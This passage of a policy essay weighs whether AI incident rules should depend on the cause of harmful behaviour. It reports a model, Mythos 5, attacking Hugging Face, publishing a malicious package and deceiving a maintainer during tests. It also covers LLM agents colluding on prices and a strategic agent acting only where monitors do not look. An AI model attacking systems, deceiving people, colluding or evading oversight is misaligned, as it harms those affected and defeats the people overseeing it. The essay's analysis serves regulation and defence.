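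The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on incident reporting, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 as one of the bill's targets. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in committee.

### Three incidents under five sets of rules

The table applies these rules to three incidents: the attack on Hugging Face, Claude Mythos 5's publication of a malicious package during a test for Anthropic, and its deception of a project's maintainer during a test by UK AISI. The three bills are treated as if they were in force and covered the models. Except for California's position on the first two incidents, the answers are readings of the texts, not official decisions.

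| Rules | Attack on Hugging Face | Malicious package | Deceived maintainer | Does the cause matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Possibly reportable, as a serious breach | Possibly reportable, as a serious breach | Probably not, since no harm resulted | Not for the duty to report |
| SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable | Probably not | Yes, unless someone is hurt |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, because it began in a test | Probably not, for the same reason | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes, for most triggers |
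| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reportable | Probably reportable | Probably reportable | Partly, but capabilities also count |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably reportable, as a loss of control | Arguably a loss of control | Unclear | Mainly for deception |

Mythos 5's lies to the maintainer are the clearest deception of the three, but they fit SB 53 poorly because the law covers deception of the developer, and the maintainer had nothing to do with Anthropic. It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act applies, because UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so the model did not have to escape from anything.

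All three incidents happened during tests, so the wording of the testing exclusions affects the answers at least as much as the treatment of causes does. Tests are excluded for a good reason, because developers would otherwise have to report every simulated attack. But that reason doesn't apply once a test affects people outside it. A legislature could limit the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment, which someone can check without knowing why the model acted.

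### Google DeepMind's four categories

Developers also write rules for themselves. Google DeepMind's safety plan of April 2025, by Shah and colleagues, divides AI risks into four groups by what drives them. In *misuse*, a user deliberately gets the system to do harm against the developer's wishes. *Misalignment* differs from *mistakes* in that the system knows it will cause harm. *Structural risks* arise when many people, organizations or AI systems interact and no single one is at fault.

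The plan treats each group differently. It recommends preventing misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from the wrong people through security, restricted access and monitoring. The developer relies on ordinary safety engineering if the system did not know it would cause harm, and treats the system as an untrusted insider if it did know. The plan leaves structural risks aside because a single developer can't remove them by changing its own model.

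In Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5, the incident would count as a mistake under the July explanation but as misalignment under the September one, so a developer that applied the plan mechanically would have switched to a different set of safeguards.

This matters less in a plan than in a law, because a developer can use both kinds of safeguard and revise its diagnosis as evidence comes in. The plan's broad definition of "knowingly" also helps, because Mythos 5's biased reasoning could count as misalignment even if nobody established what the model believed. But a developer that waited for a diagnosis before restricting the model would leave the weaker safeguards in place during the weeks when it knew least about the cause.

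### High prices without an agreement

Structural risks are especially hard to address with laws that depend on finding someone at fault. In American price-fixing law, for example, the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from *agreeing* to restrain trade, but a company may generally watch a rival's prices and decide by itself to match them. Whether high prices are illegal therefore depends on how they came about, and pricing algorithms can produce them without an agreement.

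Suppose two suppliers sell the same bandages to hospitals. Each earns $10,000 a week if both charge a high price and $6,000 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns $15,000 that week, but its rival matches the cut from the following week.

| Total profit after | Keeping the price high | Cutting the price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 weeks | $20,000 | $21,000 |
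| 3 weeks | $30,000 | $27,000 |

An algorithm that looks at least three weeks ahead and predicts that its rival will match a price cut will keep its price high. If both suppliers use such algorithms, hospitals pay more, even though the suppliers have never communicated.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated markets in which simple reinforcement-learning algorithms set prices against each other. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish a rival's price cut with a temporary price war. This took long training, which left some doubt about whether it could happen in a real market.

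Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent could see both sides' past prices but could not send messages, and was instructed to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Prices settled above the competitive level, though less far above it when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The agents with the higher prices also wrote more often about avoiding price wars. The simulated market had two sellers and was much simpler than a real industry with many firms and changing costs, but the experiment shows that a small change in an innocent-looking instruction can affect what customers pay.

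Models can also collude openly. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated businesses, reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed fixed prices to three rival vending-machine operators. Messages like these look much more like an agreement, but if only the agents had exchanged them, a court would still have to decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

Some states have changed their laws in response to pricing software. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers any *common pricing algorithm*, one that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing another business into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. It also lets plaintiffs begin a conspiracy lawsuit with less detail than before. New York's law, in force since December 2025, treats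 landlords as having made an unlawful agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that coordinates prices among them.

The New York law goes further because following the software's recommendation can replace proof of an actual agreement. But it applies only to housing and still requires knowledge or recklessness. Neither law clearly covers the bandage suppliers, which have separate algorithms. Even if both suppliers used the same language model, California's law would still require a conspiracy or coercion.

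A law based on high prices alone would close the gap, but it would also catch suppliers whose costs had risen. Regulators would have to estimate what the price would have been under competition, which is often difficult. A narrower rule could adapt Ward and colleagues' test for intention. Regulators would run each supplier's algorithm against a simulated rival that never responds to price cuts. If the algorithm then lowered its price, the threat of retaliation had probably been keeping the price up.

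## When ignoring the cause is the better way to manage risk

Regulators can spend months testing a pricing algorithm against a simulated rival because the harm from overpriced bandages builds slowly. A wholesaler whose agent has just deleted a hospital's records has to decide much sooner what the agent may do tomorrow. It can act on the most likely cause, investigate first, or choose a response that works whatever the cause. The best choice depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do and how reliable the investigation is.

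### A cheap repair or a costly restriction

Suppose the developer offers two responses (all figures are invented). A narrow repair retrains the agent so that it no longer fixes errors by emptying records. It costs $2,000 and works only if the agent had learned a shortcut. A broad restriction requires a person's approval before the agent changes any record. It costs $20,000, mostly in staff time, and works either way. There is a 10% chance that the cause was strategic, meaning that the agent was pursuing an aim of its own and would find another way to pursue it after the repair. In that case, the wholesaler and its customers would lose $1 million if the developer had only made the repair.

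The repair alone costs 2 + 10% × 1,000 = 102 on average, and the restriction costs 20, so the restriction is much better even though the repair would be enough nine times out of ten.

The developer could also investigate, restrict the agent if the diagnosis is strategic, and repair it otherwise. The average cost is then:

p × [s × B + (1 − s) × (N + L)] + (1 − p) × [f × B + (1 − f) × N]

Here p is the chance that the cause is strategic, s is the share of strategic cases that the diagnosis catches, and f is the share of shortcut cases that it mistakes for strategic ones. The table assumes that f is 10%. N is the cost of the narrow repair, B is the cost of the broad restriction, and L is the loss.

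| Response | Average cost if the loss is 1,000 | Average cost if the loss is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Repair without a diagnosis | 102 | 12 |
| Restrict without a diagnosis | 20 | 20 |
| Act on a diagnosis that catches 70% of strategic cases | 35 | 8 |
| Act on a diagnosis that catches 95% of strategic cases | 10 | 6 |

With a loss of 1,000, the diagnosis has to catch more than about 85% of strategic cases to do better than the restriction. Repairing an agent instead of restricting it saves 18 but risks a loss of 1,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a strategic cause is below 1.8%. After the diagnosis clears an agent, that chance is still 3.6% if the diagnosis catches 70% of strategic cases, but 0.6% if it catches 95%.

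Like the Hand formula for negligence, this calculation compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it prevents. It also accounts for the chance that the developer is wrong about the cause. It leaves out the cost of the investigation, but a perfect diagnosis would reduce the average cost from 20 to 3.8, so an investigation is worth at most about 16.

### Conditions that favor restriction

A diagnosis has to be more accurate when the possible harm is greater. If the loss were 10,000, the diagnosis would have to catch about 98.5% of strategic cases. If the loss were 100, using even the 70% diagnosis would be the best response in the table, and restricting every agent would be the worst.

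Nobody knows how many strategic cases a diagnosis would catch in real AI systems. To measure that, researchers need systems whose aims they already know. They can train some on purpose, but a method that catches those might miss a system that acquired its aims by accident. Even if a method caught all 20 known cases in a trial, its true catch rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%, barely above the break-even point. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still revised its diagnosis of their attacks within two months.

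Some safeguards are cheap and work for every cause. If the wholesaler could prevent the whole loss by keeping backups at a cost of 3, a perfect diagnosis would save it only 0.9 on average, and an investigation would probably cost more than that. Engineers of physical plants often have such safeguards available. The Stuxnet malware damaged centrifuges in Iran by making them spin too fast. A mechanical speed limiter would have protected them equally well whether the cause was malware or an innocent software bug. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* describes each layer of protection in a plant as a defense against one hazardous event, which may have several causes.

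Restriction also has an advantage when time is short. Hugging Face locked the last of the attacking agents out of its systems a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. To do this, Hugging Face did not need to know whose agents they were or why they were attacking.

Legal scholars have made a related argument. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that regulation target the uses and impact of AI instead of its technical specification, and that lawmakers use technical proxies sparingly. This advice is about how lawmakers define the systems they regulate, so it supports rules that ignore mechanism only indirectly. But a rule that depends on whether a model was reward hacking is likely to become outdated, just like one that depends on how engineers built the model.

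### Who gains from a mild diagnosis

The developer usually investigates its own model, and it gains by concluding that the cause is a shortcut, which saves it 18 in the example. Kolt (2024) points out that leading AI laboratories face heavy pressure to outpace each other and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause. Suppose the developer would pay only a tenth of the loss of 1,000. The repair alone would then cost it 2 + 10% × 100 = 12, which is less than the restriction, so it would choose the repair without any diagnosis, even though the expected cost to everyone together is 102.

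A developer can reach a convenient answer without lying if it stops investigating once a mild explanation fits the evidence. If that habit reduced the share of strategic cases it caught from 95% to 70%, the average loss would rise from 10 to 35. Anthropic's revision counts against the most cynical view, because the company replaced a comfortable explanation with a damaging one. But until then, a rule that relied on the comfortable explanation would have applied the lighter treatment.

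A regulator could ignore the diagnosis, so that the developer gains nothing by reporting a mild cause. It could also check the diagnosis. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, argues that if regulators rely on companies to report problems with systems already in use, someone has to spot-check the reports. Making the developer pay for the full loss would help too, since it would then count the public's losses as its own, at least those it can afford.

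### What only the cause can reveal

A developer that never learns why its agent deleted the records has to keep the restriction in place, along with its drawbacks. It also can't choose a repair with much confidence. If an employee's instruction had been ambiguous, retraining the agent to leave records alone would do little good, because the agent would still misread the next ambiguous instruction. Some remedies have to be in place before the problem appears. Inoculation prompting, for example, helps only if the developer expects its training to reward cheating.

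The cause also matters when the agent gets a new task. If the wholesaler wants to use the agent for invoices, a record of what it did to the customer database is a limited guide to how it will handle them. An agent that learned to empty faulty records might send out blank invoices. One that emptied them to get a clean report might invent the missing amounts, which would be harder to notice. The approval rule for the database wouldn't cover either case unless somebody had extended it.

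The strongest reason to learn the cause is that some causes adapt to safeguards. Engineers have long treated accidents and attacks as separate problems, with safety specialists working on accidents and security specialists on attacks. Within safety, they also distinguish two kinds of fault. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace health and safety, attributes random hardware failures to physical faults such as wear and tear, and systematic faults to errors in a system's specification or design.

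A spare part is a good defense against wear. If two pumps each fail on one day in 100, and the failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same day only once in 10,000 days. But if the same software error stops both pumps whenever the temperature drops below freezing, the second pump doesn't help. Rausand therefore counts layers of protection as independent only if engineers can show that no common cause could defeat them together. A shortcut that an agent learned in training resembles the software error because every copy of the agent has it, so a second copy would be a poor choice to check the first one's work.

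An opponent who plans poses a different kind of risk. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticize the use of methods designed for engineered systems to estimate the risk of terrorism. Unlike a worn valve, terrorists can gather information and compare ways of attacking before they choose one. Suppose a monitor reviews 90% of an AI agent's actions. If the agent deletes records out of habit, about a tenth of its deletions will escape review. If it can tell which actions will go unreviewed and deletes records only in those cases, all of its deletions will escape review.

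Brown and Cox also warn that acting on an estimate of what an adversary will do can make the estimate wrong. If defenders judge one target unlikely and leave it unguarded, an attacker who learns of their judgment has a reason to choose that target. The estimate may then be less accurate than a random guess. Most harmful AI behavior seen so far looks much less calculated than a terrorist's, but models do detect when they are being tested, and their behavior can depend on it.

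The wholesaler calculation has the same problem, because it assumes the diagnosis stays equally reliable however long people use it. If a strategic agent knew that developers were lenient with learned shortcuts, it would have a reason to make its behavior look like one. Even if no agent planned this, restricting every model that looks strategic would leave in service the strategic ones that look harmless.

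A safeguard that ignores the cause still has to work against the cause that is hardest to guard against. In the calculation, the restriction always worked. If a strategic agent could get past it one time in ten, perhaps by persuading a busy clerk to approve a batch of changes, the average loss would be 20 + 10% × 10% × 1,000 = 30. The developer can choose a restriction without knowing whether its agent is strategic, but it should test the restriction as though the agent were.

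### Microsoft's case for treating models as insiders

Microsoft's chief executive wants companies to take this approach from the start. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, argues that companies should treat the most advanced models as they treat powerful employees, "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Companies already manage such employees by verifying their identities, limiting their access, and keeping records of what they do.

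Nadella mainly proposes putting the controls outside the model, where the model cannot change them. He traces this to a 1970s information security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He also argues that no model should check its own work or be the only thing an important outcome depends on, and that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. He wants models to show their reasoning too, but considers this insufficient because nobody yet knows how to make that written reasoning consistently faithful.

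Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat a model as an untrusted insider only when addressing misalignment. Nadella would treat every advanced model this way, so a company would not have to diagnose the cause of a model's behavior first. His approach fits the evidence about Mythos 5 well, since the same controls would have helped whether the model was confused or biased.

Nadella supports the proposal by claiming that nobody can attribute a model's behavior to particular training data or weights. That is broadly fair, but a little too pessimistic about finding causes in general, since the replays of Mythos 5's attacks showed which information changed its behavior. The proposal doesn't depend on the claim. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the proposal, because it sells the kind of software that companies would use to control their models.

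Cost is a bigger difficulty. In the example, a 10% chance of a strategic cause was at least imaginable because the agent had already deleted records. Among all the agents a company uses, perhaps one in 1,000 would be strategic, so restricting an agent would avoid an average loss of 1, far less than the 20 it costs. Cheap controls, such as permanent records of every action, might still be worthwhile for every agent. Human approval of each step makes sense mainly for agents that could do much more damage, such as those with access to a hospital's medicine orders.

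Nadella wants companies to promptly notify the people affected by a failure and to tell the industry what went wrong and which controls failed. Investigators can usually identify the failed control without determining why the model acted as it did. The wholesaler, for example, already knows that its agent could delete records without a backup.

### How aviation separates cause from blame

Aviation investigators look for causes in great detail but leave blame to others. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets the rules for investigations in an annex to its founding treaty. Under these rules, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) adds that any proceedings to assign blame or liability must be separate. The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board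 report in a civil lawsuit for damages, so a manufacturer has less reason to fear that an honest answer to investigators will appear in a claim against it. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers similar protection for their incident reports.

Deliberate attacks have made this separation harder to maintain. When someone had apparently shot down or sabotaged a plane, some countries ended the safety investigation without publishing a final report. ICAO's governing council responded in March 2026 by amending the rules, effective November 2028. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), the amendment clarifies that countries must complete the investigation whether or not an unlawful act was involved. Even if a missile brought a plane down, airlines can learn from the investigation which routes to avoid and how quickly warnings reached the crew.

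Intention still affects who leads an accident investigation. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation normally has priority over those of other federal agencies. But the Board must give that priority to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chairman, determines that an intentional criminal act may have caused the accident. The separation between safety and criminal investigations also often fails in practice. The law firm DAC Beachcroft finds that parallel criminal or judicial proceedings are the most common reason for delays in publishing accident reports. Some countries suspend the safety investigation or restrict its access to evidence until the criminal case is over.

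The amendment addresses a conflict of interest like the one AI companies face when they investigate their own models. A country may have to investigate a crash on its territory that its own forces could have caused. New guidance encourages, but doesn't require, such a country to hand the investigation to another country or a regional body, or to invite observers. The amendment also clarifies that investigators must have unrestricted access to all the evidence without delay. METR did not have such access when it studied the attack on Hugging Face. An outside investigator with an accident board's powers could have examined how the behavior arose in training, if it also had staff with the right expertise.

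### What an average leaves out

Comparing average costs is typical of *risk regulation*, which tries to reduce harm across a whole population before it happens. Kaminski, a law professor, thinks this approach suits AI in many ways, because the harms can be widespread and hard to trace. But it has known weaknesses, which Kaminski calls "policy baggage". Regulators tend to neglect harms that they can't easily measure. A count of injuries would leave out most of what sycophancy does to people's judgment. Regulators can also hide value judgments in technical decisions or treat a risk as zero because they don't know its size. In one of Kaminski's examples, regulators assumed that buried nuclear waste would stay where it was, although they knew they couldn't be sure. The rock had fractures that let water through, and water can carry plutonium.

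The same criticism applies to the wholesaler's calculation, because nobody could say that the chance of a strategic cause is exactly 10%. But choosing between repair and restriction requires much less precision. With a loss of 1,000, the restriction is better whenever the chance is above 1.8%, so the wholesaler only has to judge whether the chance is clearly higher than that. If it can't tell, it should say so instead of choosing a number to justify the cheaper response.

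Kaminski's other main criticism is that risk regulation usually offers nothing to the people it fails to protect. The restriction causes smaller losses on average, but that does not help a patient whose medicine did not arrive. Compensation would help the patient, and the prospect of paying it would give the developer a reason to take care. Lawsuits can also uncover information that regulators missed, and their results can lead to better rules. Kaminski adds that letting people challenge a decision treats them with dignity, which a calculation of total losses cannot do.

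The choice of responses is also biased toward keeping the technology. Kaminski uses legal scholar Jessica Eaglin's term "techno-correctionist" for the habit of trying to fix a technology without considering whether to use it at all. Both of the developer's offers keep the agent in service. The wholesaler might do better with a clerk and ordinary database software, particularly if its staff spend as long approving the agent's changes as they would making the changes themselves.

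In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski criticizes lawmakers for making too little use of mandatory kill switches, emergency procedures, and thresholds at which a company must shut down a system. These tools mostly don't depend on knowing why a system behaves harmfully. Later proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act would provide some of them.

### Cause-blind at first, cause-sensitive later

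The wholesaler can change its approach over time. It could ignore the cause while limiting the damage and compensating the people affected, then use what it has learned when the developer repairs the agent and returns it to service.

Suppose the loss of 20 from restricting the agent covers a full year. A quick look at the agent's records catches 70% of strategic cases, and a three-month investigation catches 95%. Acting on the quick look leads to an average loss of about 35, compared with 20 for restricting the agent all year. Restricting it only during the three-month investigation, then acting on the more accurate diagnosis, reduces the average loss to about 14. That is 5 from the first three months plus about 9 from later restrictions, repairs and missed cases.

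OpenAI did something similar with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. It restored the earlier version within days and published its fuller account of the training changes afterward. This case was unusually easy because a working replacement was available. Restricting an agent can itself cause harm. If the wholesaler's agent also arranges deliveries, suspending it might delay more medicines than the deletion did. Investigators can also learn less from a restricted agent, so they have to rely more on simulations, which some models recognize.

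For these reasons, the wholesaler should not restrict the agent after every error. It could decide based on what the agent had access to and how much damage the agent could have done, both of which people can establish on the first day. If the possible loss is 100, repairing the agent at once, even without a diagnosis, would cost less on average than restricting it for a full year.

Compensation can also begin without a diagnosis, although someone still has to show that the agent contributed to the injury. Kaminski mentions that regulators could set up a compensation scheme outside the courts, and cites a proposal modeled on the American scheme for vaccine injuries. In the earlier example, sycophancy caused ten of 30 chatbot users' injuries, but nobody could tell which ten. Such a scheme could pay each of the 30 people a third of their losses. The developer would then pay for all the harm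 it had caused, $50 million, but two-thirds of the money would go to people it had not harmed. It is debatable whether that is fair, but it seems better than paying nobody.

Once the agent is under control, the developer needs to find the cause and can test a diagnosis by checking what it predicts. If the agent learned to empty faulty records because training rewarded a clean error list, changing the reward should stop the deletions in replays and similar shortcuts on tasks not used in the repair. If the shortcuts continue on those tasks, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, and the restriction should stay.

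The developer's incentive to find a mild cause is strongest when re-release is being decided, because a mild cause would end an expensive restriction. The developer should therefore have to make the case for re-release, and someone independent should check it. Kaminski suggests *revocable licensing*, in which a regulator approves a system for use, monitors it, and withdraws approval if harm appears. This works for harm that builds up gradually, but it would offer little protection against a strategic agent that behaved well until it could do something irreversible. Agents with that much power need either a much better diagnosis or permanent limits.

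The wholesaler could re-release the agent in stages, letting it work first on a copy of the database, then on live records with a clerk's approval, and later without approval. At every stage, the wholesaler would back up live records before the agent deleted any, since backups cost little and protect the hospital whatever the agent is doing. If the investigation never finds a cause, the agent can still be useful, but a clerk would continue to approve its work on live records.
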